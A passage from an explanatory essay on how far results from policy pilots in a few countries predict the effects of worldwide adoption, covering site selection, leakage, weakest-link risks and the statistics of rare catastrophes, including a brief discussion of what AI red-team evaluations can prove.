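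Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller after national adoption than in the experiment. The figure is rough, partly because growth was not the main aim of many of the policies. It also combines the effects of site choice and of officials' extra effort, which are hard to separate because richer places tended to have more ambitious leaders. The version that the Journal of Political Economy published in 2025 keeps their main conclusions, which are that most sites were unusually favourable, that officials made efforts they could not repeat, and that the central government did not fully recognise either.

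A national pilot of an international recommendation would probably attract extra help. Donors may pay for staff, foreign experts may visit every month, and a minister may have promised the United Nations that the pilot will succeed. The malaria vaccine pilot avoided some of this by giving the vaccine through ordinary clinics. Other pilots could publish what they spent beyond a normal budget, or run for a final year without the extra money so that governments considering the measure could see how much of the effect remains.

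### The same measure under different institutions

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) compared two organisations running the same programme in the same kind of school. Earlier trials had found that children learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts, outside the civil service. A contract teacher is cheaper than a permanent one and, at least in theory, loses the job if the work is poor. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces into three groups of 64. One group received no extra teacher, one received a teacher through World Vision, an international charity, and one received a teacher through the government. The contracts were the same, and the experiment ran for 17 months.

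Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and hardly at all in the government's. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and 0.18 is a respectable gain for a school programme. These figures adjust for the schools' scores before the programme, which by chance were somewhat higher in the government group. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 in the charity's schools and 0.12 in the government's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, but the difference is less certain than people who cite the study sometimes suggest.

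The government's schools received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited three months on average for late salaries, compared with two in the charity's schools. A larger problem began four months into the experiment, when the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make the 18,000 permanent. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the experiment, but those working for the government may have expected to keep their jobs however they performed. Of these teachers, 38 per cent felt that the union represented their interests, compared with 15 per cent of those working for the charity. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap in test scores to the dispute, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

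A small trial may go smoothly because it threatens nobody, with opposition starting only when a government tries to adopt the measure for everyone. If three countries require firms to report AI malfunctions, the firms may put up with it. They might fight a similar law in fifty countries, and the pilot would be little help in predicting how well governments would withstand that pressure.

The Kenyan government could apparently run the programme well if it got the details right. Scores rose by about half a standard deviation in government schools where officials hired the teachers centrally, paid them more and trained parents' committees to supervise them. This estimate is very uncertain because only four schools had this combination. The national programme left out the training. Other governments often copy a policy without the part that made it work, sometimes because that part is expensive.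 They may also fail by copying too closely. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026), a study of Chinese policy documents from 2004 to 2020, finds that tighter central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost.

### Correcting for the mix of countries

If researchers know which features of a country change the effect of a measure, they can correct for having tried it in an unusual mix of countries. They estimate the effect separately for each type of country, then average the estimates using the proportions in the target population, meaning the countries that have yet to decide. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, give the general formula:

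P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the measure, y is the outcome and z is the type of country. The term do(x) means that somebody introduces the measure deliberately, as opposed to researchers observing countries that happen to have it. P(y | do(x), z) is how likely the outcome is when pilot countries of type z introduce the measure, and P\*(z) is the share of type z in the target population. The sign Σ_z means adding up over all types. For average effects, the formula becomes:

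effect in the target = sum over types of (effect in pilot countries of that type × share of that type in the target)

Suppose that a reporting rule shortens the time that firms take to repair a dangerous fault by 10 days in high-capacity states, whose agencies have enough money and trained staff, and by 2 days in low-capacity ones. If 80 per cent of the pilot countries are high-capacity, the average effect in the pilot is

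0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 days

If only 30 per cent of the world's countries are high-capacity, the expected effect of adoption everywhere is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 days

The simple average from the pilot is nearly twice as large as it should be, although every measurement in it was correct.

Pilot results may need to be weighted by something other than the share of countries. If most of the laboratories that work with a dangerous virus are in a few rich states, for example, results for a biosafety rule should be weighted by the share of laboratories, and the result from high-capacity countries would count for more.

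Reweighting needs at least one pilot country of each type. If every pilot country is high-capacity, the estimated worldwide effect is 3 + 0.7e days, where e is the unknown effect in low-capacity countries. If e could be anything from 0 to 10, the worldwide effect lies between 3 and 10 days, and no statistical method can narrow this range without further assumptions. If the rule could backfire in low-capacity countries, for example because firms bribe the new inspectors, e might be negative and the worldwide effect could be less than 3 days.

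One low-capacity pilot country is better than none, but the reweighted average then depends heavily on that country's result. Suppose one of five pilot countries is low-capacity. The simple average gives its result a weight of 20 per cent, and the reweighted average gives it 70 per cent. If something unusual happens there and the measured effect is 4 days too high, the reweighted estimate for the world will be 2.8 days too high.

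The correction also fails if the types leave out something important. Allcott had unusually good data on the households in the first ten electricity trials, and reweighted them to resemble the households in the later sites. The predicted saving stayed at about 1.7 per cent, 0.41 percentage points above the true figure. Another standard method did worse. It predicted that savings would rise to about 1.9 per cent, because homes with electric heating save more and were three times as common in the later sites, but savings fell. Features of the utilities, such as their ownership and size, mattered a lot, but even these explained less than a third of the decline over time, and 61 of the 101 later sites fell outside the range of the first ten on such features.

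National pilots would have fewer sites and worse data. Capacity is also hard to measure, and two countries with the same score may differ in whether firms trust the regulator. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) cites research in which institutional quality, trust in institutions, the urban-rural mix, and racial and ethnic context each affected whether findings held elsewhere. If each of these four features had only two possible values, there would be 16 types of country, and few pilot programs would cover more than three or four of them.

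### What a handful of countries can prove

Evaluators need to know whether the measure had any effect in the pilot countries before they ask whether the result will hold in others. Having only a few countries also limits how well they can detect an effect, even if the organisers assign the measure at random.

Suppose that six countries volunteer and the organisers draw two by lot to start, leaving four for comparison. There are 15 possible pairs:

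6! / (2! × 4!) = 15

If the measure does nothing, each country would have had the same outcome whether or not it was drawn for the pilot. The evaluators can therefore treat each of the 15 possible pairs as the pilot countries and calculate the difference in outcomes between that pair and the other countries. The p-value is the share of pairs with a difference at least as favourable as the real one. At best, the two pilot countries outperform all the others. Only one pair can do this, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or about 0.067. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this pilot could not produce a significant result even if the measure worked perfectly.

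The limit falls quickly as more countries join:

| Volunteers | Pilot countries | Possible assignments | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 7 | 2 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With ten volunteers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, which occurs only if all five pilot countries do better than all five of the others. One bad year in one pilot country can prevent that. If the test counts large differences in either direction, the smallest p-value doubles when the groups are equal in size, because swapping the groups gives a difference of the same size in the opposite direction.

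The 0.05 threshold is a convention, and a government could sensibly adopt a cheap measure on weaker evidence, especially if engineers or doctors understand why it should work. But if the organisers draw two pilot countries from only six volunteers and plan to judge the result by statistical significance, they should know in advance that the pilot will fail that test.

Some measures can be tested in many areas within each country. The malaria pilot covered only Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, but it randomised 158 areas, so its evaluators could detect a fairly small change in deaths. A ministry could randomise hospital inspections in the same way, though it could hardly do so with a national liability law. Including more areas makes the results for the pilot countries more precise, but it adds no evidence from other countries.

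### Choosing the pilot countries

The organisers of a pilot usually take whichever suitable countries agree, which evaluators call convenience or purposive sampling. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) explains that this kind of sampling biases the result whenever a site's chance of taking part is related to how well the measure works there. One remedy is stratified random sampling, in which organisers sort all the countries into groups, for example by income and region, and draw some at random from each group. If a country refuses, they invite another from the same group. Stratified sampling works less well if many countries refuse, because those that accept may differ from the rest of their group in ways that nobody recorded.

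In Allcott's data, a modest number of randomly chosen sites predicted the overall average better than a much larger number of early adopters. But with only two or three sites, a random draw can easily miss an important type of country. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, used data from South Asia to study where to run experiments with mobile money. Policies based on the best-chosen sites did much better than policies based on random sites or on the sites with the largest expected effects. Starting where success looks most likely could therefore be a mistake. However, Gechter and colleagues had an economic model of how the effects should vary from place to place, and nobody has a comparable model for pandemic plans or AI incident reporting.

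Other recent methods require less. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (Montiel Olea, Prallon and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of sites like placing a few warehouses among many shops. The organisers set a distance between each pair of countries, representing the most that the effect could plausibly differ between them. They then choose the k pilot countries that minimise the sum of the distances from each country to its nearest pilot. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, including large differences in effects between places, this choice minimises the worst-case loss from acting on the wrong evidence. They compare only methods that choose sites deliberately rather than at random.

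In an invented example, six countries have capacity scores of 20, 30, 40, 70, 80 and 90, and the distance between two countries is the difference in their scores. If there is money for two pilots, the best choice is the countries scoring 30 and 80, because the distances from each country to its nearest pilot then add up to only 40. If only the three strongest countries volunteer, the lowest possible total is 130. If the country scoring 40 can also be persuaded to join, pilots there and in the country scoring 80 reduce the total to 50, which is almost as good as a free choice among all six.

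A related method, Egami and Lee's synthetic purposive sampling, picks sites so that weighted averages of them resemble the places left out. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* describes a method that guards against one particular difference between the pilot countries and later adopters, such as weaker institutions in the later adopters. The organisers name the difference in advance, and the method selects sites that limit the worst error if the target countries do differ in that way. This second method may suit international bodies best, since they often know which difference worries them but lack reliable data on much else.

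Governments could use any of these methods with a spreadsheet and some expert help. The distances would be partly guesswork, but the organisers could check whether the same countries rank highest under different guesses. Getting consent is harder. China's central government made badly skewed choices even though it can order a province to take part. An international body has no such power over countries, but it can pay them. Allcott suggests making an extra effort to recruit especially reluctant partners. For countries, this would mean covering the costs of one or two poor or hesitant states instead of adding another rich one that was keen anyway.

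Choosing countries deliberately is in some tension with calculating p-values, which assumes that a lottery decided who went first. Organisers can combine the two by recruiting pairs of similar countries and tossing a coin to decide which country in each pair goes first. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. An unrestricted draw of five countries from the same ten could give a p-value as low as 1/252. But if two of the pairs consist of low-capacity countries, pairing guarantees that the pilot includes two of these countries, while an unrestricted draw would leave out all four about one time in 42.

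## What can be seen only when most countries adopt?

Even if pilot countries closely resemble the rest of the world, they try a measure when almost no other country has it. If five of 190 countries take part, each adopts the measure when only about 2 per cent of the others have. A measure that works well in all five can have a much larger or smaller effect once nearly every country has adopted it.

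### Adopting alone and adopting together

Let Y(d, s) stand for the outcome in one country, such as its yearly number of dangerous laboratory accidents. The first term, d, is 1 if the country adopts the measure and 0 if it does not, and s is the share of other countries that adopt. Then:

effect of adopting alone = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

effect of everyone adopting = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The two effects differ by Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the change in a country that already has the measure when all the others adopt it too. In a five-country pilot, s stays close to zero, so evaluators learn almost nothing about this difference, however many years of data they collect.

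The benefits that appear only when most countries adopt a policy can be large. The United States kept vaccinating against smallpox for years after eliminating it at home, because travellers could bring the virus back. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett cites an estimate that worldwide eradication was worth $150 million a year to the United States. The benefit to the whole world was about $1.35 billion a year, against roughly $100 million in international aid for the campaign. A pilot of smallpox elimination in five countries would have shown the costs and the lives saved there, but none of the savings from stopping vaccination. Barrett regards those savings as the only reason to eradicate a disease instead of keeping it under tight control.

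### When the risk moves abroad

Suppose that a pilot country cuts a risky activity, such as experiments with a dangerous virus, by 10 units a year, and that 6 of those units move to countries without the rule. The pilot country records a fall of 10, but the world's total falls by only 4. Economists call this leakage and express it as a rate:

leakage rate = increase abroad ÷ reduction at home = 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent

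A comparison group can make the error worse. If the 6 units are split evenly among three comparison countries, each gains 2, and the difference-in-differences estimate is −10 − 2 = −12. The evaluators would report that the rule cut 12 units, when it lowered the world's total by only 4.

With full adoption, the 6 units that left during the pilot cannot move to another country. If they all stop, the rule achieves the full reduction of 10. But the pilot showed only that 4 units stop. The other 6 left because leaving was easy, and firms that cannot leave may instead hide the work or fight the rule in court. The reduction under full adoption could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 10. Leakage also may not shrink steadily as more governments join, because one large country outside the agreement might have room for all 6 units.

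Climate policy is the best-measured real case. In an emissions trading system, a government caps total emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits within the cap. The 38 systems operating in 2025 covered about 23 per cent of the world's emissions, so firms had many places to move to. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere as a share of the cut under the cap. In 25 modelling studies, leakage rates averaged 27 per cent and ranged from −8 per cent, meaning that emissions abroad fell too, to 90 per cent. The estimated rate was about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10 per cent of global emissions that a scheme covered. In one model, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 per cent to 3 per cent when China joined the European Union's efforts.

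Studies of what firms actually did are less alarming about trade in goods. Chen and colleagues pooled three of them and found no significant effect, though most such research covers years when the European Union protected vulnerable industries with generous free permits. The evidence of leakage is stronger for investment. French, German and Chinese firms put more of their new subsidiaries in places without carbon trading, even though permits in China's pilot schemes cost only about $5 a tonne on average. Power companies in the north-eastern United States also appear to have responded to a regional scheme by buying more electricity from gas-fired plants in neighbouring states. Electricity can come from another state the same day, while a new factory takes years to build, so a two-year pilot would probably detect leakage through electricity purchases but miss most leakage through investment.

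Carbon leakage varies widely between countries. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median is about 3 per cent, but the mean is 14 per cent, because leakage is much higher in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020), a modelling study, puts leakage from a Danish carbon tax at around 70 per cent and attributes this to EU climate policies. Under a common cap, for example, firms elsewhere in the EU can use permits that Danish firms no longer need. Small, open, well-run countries like Denmark are likely to volunteer for pilots, and they might report far more leakage than a large country would.

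Past leakage may also be a poor guide to leakage under stricter policies, because low carbon prices gave firms little reason to move. According to *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, the average carbon price at aluminium, cement and steel plants in 140 countries was $1.40 a tonne in January 2015 and still only $11 in December 2021.

Governments can limit leakage by changing the policy itself as well as by recruiting more countries. In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to reduce chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that every UN member later ratified it. Barrett attributes this to trade restrictions on countries that stayed out and payments to developing countries for the extra costs of complying. A pilot of the chemical controls alone would have left out the parts of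 the treaty that stopped production from moving.

### Weakest links, best shots and sums

How much a few countries can achieve depends on how their efforts combine. A public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew attention to cases where it equals the smallest contribution, as with the links of a chain, or the largest. Barrett applies the same distinction to countries:

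| Type of public good | Amount the world gets | Example | What success in five countries achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | All contributions added together | Cutting greenhouse gases | Their own reductions, less any leakage |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Discovering how to make a vaccine | Possibly everything |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease | No eradication until every other country succeeds |

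A private American foundation funded research in the United States on both of the main polio vaccines, which countries all over the world now use. A pilot that produced a cheap, reliable way to screen orders for dangerous DNA might be similarly useful, because other governments could copy it. The findings of any pilot are partly a best-shot good, meaning that one successful effort can serve every country. This tempts governments to wait for someone else to run the pilot.

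The type of good can also affect how hard countries try. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to contribute closer to the ideal amount in weakest-link cases than when efforts add up, because each person can spoil the result for everyone. Barrett makes a similar point about the last country with a disease, which has a strong reason to eliminate the disease because it can then stop vaccinating. Ministries in a pilot have less reason to make the effort, since nearly every other country is doing nothing. Low compliance in the pilot countries may therefore poorly predict compliance under a worldwide agreement.

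Many catastrophic risks resemble the weakest-link case because any one country could start a disaster that reaches all the others. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a study of COVID-19 using game theory, describes how one country that relaxes its controls and provokes an outbreak endangers everyone. To see what this means for a pilot, imagine 100 countries that each have a 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a global catastrophe, independently of one another. The world escapes only if all of them do, so its yearly chance of catastrophe is

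1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.52 per cent

Now five pilot countries halve their own chance, which would be a remarkable success:

1 − (0.999⁹⁵ × 0.9995⁵) ≈ 9.29 per cent

If all 100 countries halve it, the result is very different:

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.88 per cent

The pilot countries are half as likely as before to cause a catastrophe but almost as likely as before to suffer one. The risk of suffering one falls by the same small amount in the comparison countries, so an evaluator who compared that risk in the two groups would find no difference, even with perfect data.

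This example treats all countries as equally dangerous, which is unlikely. If one careless country had a 5 per cent chance of starting a catastrophe each year and the other 99 had a 0.05 per cent chance each, the world's yearly chance would be 9.59 per cent, close to the earlier figure. Halving the risk in all 99 careful countries would lower the world's chance to 7.32 per cent. Halving it in the careless country alone would lower the world's chance slightly further, to 7.21 per cent, but that country probably won't volunteer for a pilot.

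### When firms take the rules abroad

A pilot looks less effective than it is when its benefits also reach the comparison countries. Firms can spread those benefits, because a company that works in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the pilot's rules everywhere than to run separate procedures for the pilot countries. This is a particular problem for AI laws, which often bind the same few developers wherever they apply.

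In the hypothetical pilot of AI incident reporting, repair times fell by 25 days in the pilot countries and 10 days in the comparison countries, so the evaluators estimated an effect of 15 days. But if repairs became faster in the comparison countries because firms had changed their procedures worldwide to satisfy the pilot countries, the policy caused both improvements. It would then have done more good than the evaluators reported, although later adopters would have less left to gain.

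Firms do not always behave this way. Chen and colleagues cite a study of the carbon trading schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, where regulated companies also cut emissions at sites that the rules did not cover. In China's pilot schemes, regulated firms shifted emissions to sister companies outside the schemes. A study of multinationals in the European scheme found no significant leakage within companies. Evaluators can't assume in advance which way a pilot will affect firms' behaviour elsewhere, but they can check by splitting the firms in each comparison country into those that also operate in a pilot country and those that do not. If only the first group changes its behaviour, the pilot has probably influenced it.

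### Can anyone test solar geoengineering?

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example with a haze of sulphate particles in the stratosphere. No country could confine a trial to its own borders. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three co-authors argued that nobody could test it without full-scale use.

Aircraft could test nozzles for spraying particles that cool the planet, and follow those particles for a few hours. But a lasting programme would inject material into air that already contained particles. The existing particles would probably grow larger and cool the planet less effectively, so a small trial could badly underestimate how much material a lasting programme would need. The haze would also spread. In the models that Robock and his co-authors used, even injections over the Arctic cooled the atmosphere as far south as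 30°N and weakened the summer monsoons in Africa and Asia.

Their other main objection was that natural variation in the climate would hide the effect of a small test. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree the following year. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released 1.5 million and roughly 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish any effect from natural variation. Robock and his co-authors therefore thought that a useful test would need about 5 million tonnes a year for a decade. A test that large might reduce the rains that supply food and water to more than two billion people, and stopping it suddenly would cause rapid warming.

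MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that researchers could learn something useful from a weaker test. They ran a climate model for 500 years at a time while strengthening and weakening the sunlight on a regular cycle. The planet's average temperature responded almost in proportion, which suggests that researchers could measure the response to a small change and scale it up. A regular cycle also makes the response easier to pick out from other changes in the climate. The expected error, as a fraction of the effect, is

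error = 1 / (s × u × √N)

where u is the strength of the test in watts per square metre, N is its length in years and s measures how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. For global temperature s is about 0.83. A test of 1 watt per square metre, a little over a quarter of what would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, would after 20 years have an error of 1 / (0.83 × √20), or about 27 per cent. For rainfall over India s is only 0.27, and the error would still be about half the effect after 50 years. Halving the strength of a test means running it four times as long for the same accuracy.

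Researchers could get less precise answers sooner. After a decade at 0.4 watts per square metre, they would be able to say with 90 per cent confidence that the temperature response to a full programme was at most 1.5 °C above their estimate, which could help to rule out extreme outcomes.

The reply addresses natural variation better than particle growth. MacMynowski and colleagues changed the sunlight directly in their model and treated particle growth as a separate problem. They also warned that short cycles exaggerate the effect on rainfall relative to temperature, by a factor of up to seven over India, and that a short test cannot reveal slow changes in ocean circulation. Governments could therefore learn roughly how much the planet would cool long before they learned what would happen to India's monsoon. In *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs*, Robock, MacMartin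 and colleagues (2013) considered what researchers could learn instead from volcanic eruptions and from the tracks that ships leave in clouds. These avoid the risk of a new experiment, but an eruption is also a short pulse, so its effects on rainfall are similarly hard to extrapolate.

The test MacMynowski and colleagues proposed was weak but covered the whole planet, while a national pilot tries a measure at full strength in a few countries. For some policies, a weak worldwide trial might be more informative. If every country charged a small fee on a risky activity, firms could not avoid it by moving. But nearly as many governments would have to agree to such a trial as to the full policy, and firms might respond to a large fee in ways they did not respond to a small one.

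### What to measure outside the pilot countries

Evaluators can learn a good deal about spillovers from an ordinary national pilot if they start collecting data abroad before the pilot begins. The OECD paper on trade found that carbon taxes and emissions trading increased both the volume of imports and the emissions per unit imported, so measuring volume alone would miss part of the leakage. For a biosafety rule, evaluators would want to know how much laboratory work firms in the pilot countries bought from abroad and how safely the foreign laboratories did it.

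They should also record where regulated firms open new sites, and continue for some years after the trial, because investment moves slowly. Even if no firm moves, a rule that reduces demand for a dangerous material in the pilot countries may lower its world price, and buyers elsewhere may then use more of it. Where a reliable world total exists, it is a useful check on all of these estimates, though a few small countries will rarely change it enough to notice.

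Evaluators need more than one comparison group. They should separately track countries that trade heavily with the pilot countries, since these are the most likely to receive displaced activity or benefit from changes in firms' procedures. Countries that trade little with the pilot countries give a better estimate of what would have happened without the pilot, provided they resemble the pilot countries in other ways.

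The organisers can also recruit countries that trade mostly with one another, which would show whether leakage falls when a firm faces the same rule in the countries where it would otherwise do business. This conflicts with choosing pilot countries as varied as the rest of the world. With money for five pilots, the organisers might put three in the same trading bloc and the other two in very different kinds of country.

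## How much does a pilot without a catastrophe say about catastrophic risk?

If five well-chosen countries try a measure for five years and none suffers a catastrophe, evaluators learn very little about whether the measure works. Catastrophes are rare enough that most countries get through most five-year periods without one, whatever their policies.

### The rule of three

Researchers count evidence on rare national events in country-years. One country observed for one year is one country-year, so five countries over five years make 25. If every country-year has the same chance p of a catastrophe, independently of the others, the chance that n of them all stay quiet is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 per cent standard, the highest p still compatible with a quiet record is the one that would produce such a record only one time in twenty:

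(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 25 country-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3/25, or 12 per cent a year. A country with that much risk would have a catastrophe about every eight years on average, so the pilot has ruled out only risks so high that hardly anyone believed in them.

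| Quiet country-years | Upper bound on yearly risk | Time needed with five countries |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 5 years |
| 100 | 3% | 20 years |
| 300 | 1% | 60 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 years |

A lower confidence level helps a little. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note for medical researchers, recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 80 per cent confidence, the upper bound on annual risk after 25 country-years without a catastrophe is still about 6 per cent.

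Medical researchers use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of a harm when a drug trial finds no cases of it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who took a painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected about 16 cases, because some patients have liver trouble whatever they take, so they added comparison groups. They thought they could recruit the 1,250 patients within two years, whereas a pilot in five countries would take 250 years to provide 1,250 country-years of data.

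The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that recorded no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Nobody would overlook a nuclear war, but a laboratory leak that infected five people and died out could easily go unrecorded.

### How far should quiet years move a belief?

The rule of three shows which risks the record excludes. Governments are more likely to ask whether the measure works, and Bayes' theorem gives the answer in terms of odds:

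odds after the trial = odds before × P(record if it works) / P(record if it does not)

Suppose a country's yearly risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent without the measure, and the measure either halves that risk or does nothing. The chance of 25 country-years without a catastrophe is about 88 per cent (0.995²⁵) if the measure works and about 78 per cent (0.99²⁵) if it does nothing. Such a record is therefore about 1.13 times as likely if the measure works. Somebody who gave the measure a 50 per cent chance of working before the trial should now give it 53 per cent. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, the same record would raise that chance only to 50.3 per cent.

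At the higher rate of risk, raising confidence that the measure works from 50 to 95 per cent would take about 585 country-years without a catastrophe, or 117 years with five countries. Even if the measure worked, the chance of going that long without a catastrophe would be only about 5 per cent.

A single catastrophe in the 25 country-years should lower confidence in the measure from 50 to about 36 per cent. That is a bigger change than a record without a catastrophe produces, but smaller than news coverage would suggest.

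The same calculation applies to tests of AI models, which use much larger samples. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of prompts. If it gives none on a public benchmark of 520 prompts, the result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is useful evidence. If the two possible rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the factor drops to 1.3, and a single harmful answer would be stronger evidence than a test with none. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 harmless answers can't double the odds that the model has the lower rate.

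Kaur, who works in a security company's research lab, recommends tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, rather than longer tests. If a method draws harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of safe ones, a single failed attempt is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. A country piloting a rule on screening orders for dangerous DNA could likewise learn more about the screening from disguised test orders than from years without an attack.

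### How large would a fair trial have to be?

Instead of waiting for a quiet record, evaluators could plan to count catastrophes in countries with and without the measure. Suppose they want to tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent. They want 80 per cent power, meaning that if the measure really does halve the risk, the trial will detect this four times in five. The standard formula for the number of country-years in each group is

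n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and 0.84 to the 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005,

n = 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

The two groups together need about 9,400 country-years of data. If all 193 members of the United Nations took part, half with the measure and half without, the trial would last about 49 years. Five pilot countries would need 940 years to supply the data for the group with the measure. The trial would also have to include about 70 catastrophes, 47 in the comparison group and 23 or 24 in the group with the measure, and governments should change their policies well before that many occur. If the risk were a tenth as large, the trial would need ten times as many country-years.

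Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat each country-year as independent, while many global risks are shared. COVID-19, for example, reached nearly every country within months, so recording it as 190 national pandemics would count one event 190 times. In the extreme case, where a catastrophe strikes every country or none, five countries observed for five years provide five observations instead of 25. The exact upper bound on the yearly risk is then 45 per cent, and five years without a catastrophe raise a 50 per cent confidence that the measure works to 50.6 per cent.

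A comparison group doesn't help evaluators count shared catastrophes, because both groups suffer the same ones. Evaluators can compare how badly each country fared, as researchers did with preparedness scores after COVID-19, but one pandemic lets them do so under only one set of circumstances. Any risk is also unlikely to stay at 1 per cent for 49 years while weapons, laboratories and software change.

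### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers reached the same limit when they put computers in charge of aircraft. A common requirement for critical systems in airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extravagant than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testers can conclude when a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. If they know nothing else about the program,

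chance of no failure for a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, testers would first have to observe a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years with a single machine. By the same formula, a person who knew only that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years should give even odds to another 81 years without one being used.

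Testers usually know something besides the test result. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that if the test is much shorter than the period the testers care about, their conclusion depends almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. After a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, a tester can give it even odds of running for a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that already.

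They examined the other grounds engineers give for trusting a system and found each weaker than it looked. One is the record of the method used to build it. If all n projects that used a method succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for somebody with no other knowledge. After five successes, that is 6/7. So even if five pilot countries all carried out a measure well and a sixth were just like them, the sixth would have about a one in seven chance of failing.

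Engineers also use backups. If two machines each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail together one time in a million. In practice, a machine and its backup share an environment, so they tend to fail together. Separate teams have written versions of the same program in the hope that their mistakes would differ, but an input that one version gets wrong is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely than usual to get it wrong too. Countries that all adopt the same pandemic plan could likewise fail together if they face a disease that none of them planned for.

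Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by the argument but complained that people had wrongly credited them with fixed numerical limits, when what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can gather. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt from the test's length to the simulation's accuracy. Where the evidence still falls short, they thought the decision to go ahead should be an open political one about acceptable risk. Governments that adopt a measure after a pilot without a catastrophe are also making a political decision about acceptable risk, even if they don't acknowledge it.

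Makers of driverless cars already face this problem, because road tests alone can't feasibly show that a car is safe enough. One response is staged deployment, which starts small to limit the harm while a record of safe driving builds up. The quality of that record matters as well as its length. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a failure without its type, so analysts can't tell a needless intervention from a missed danger. Even an analyst who tries to use such data cautiously may conclude that the software is more reliable than it is. A national office that counts AI incidents without separating false alarms from real malfunctions could overestimate reliability in the same way.

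### Can survivors trust a quiet history?

Even a long historical record may not make up for a short trial. Geologists can date asteroid impacts and giant eruptions over millions of years, but *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this record is biased. Nobody can look back on a disaster that wiped out humanity or prevented it from evolving, so survivors always find a history without one. On this view, estimates based on past frequencies will systematically understate the most destructive risks.

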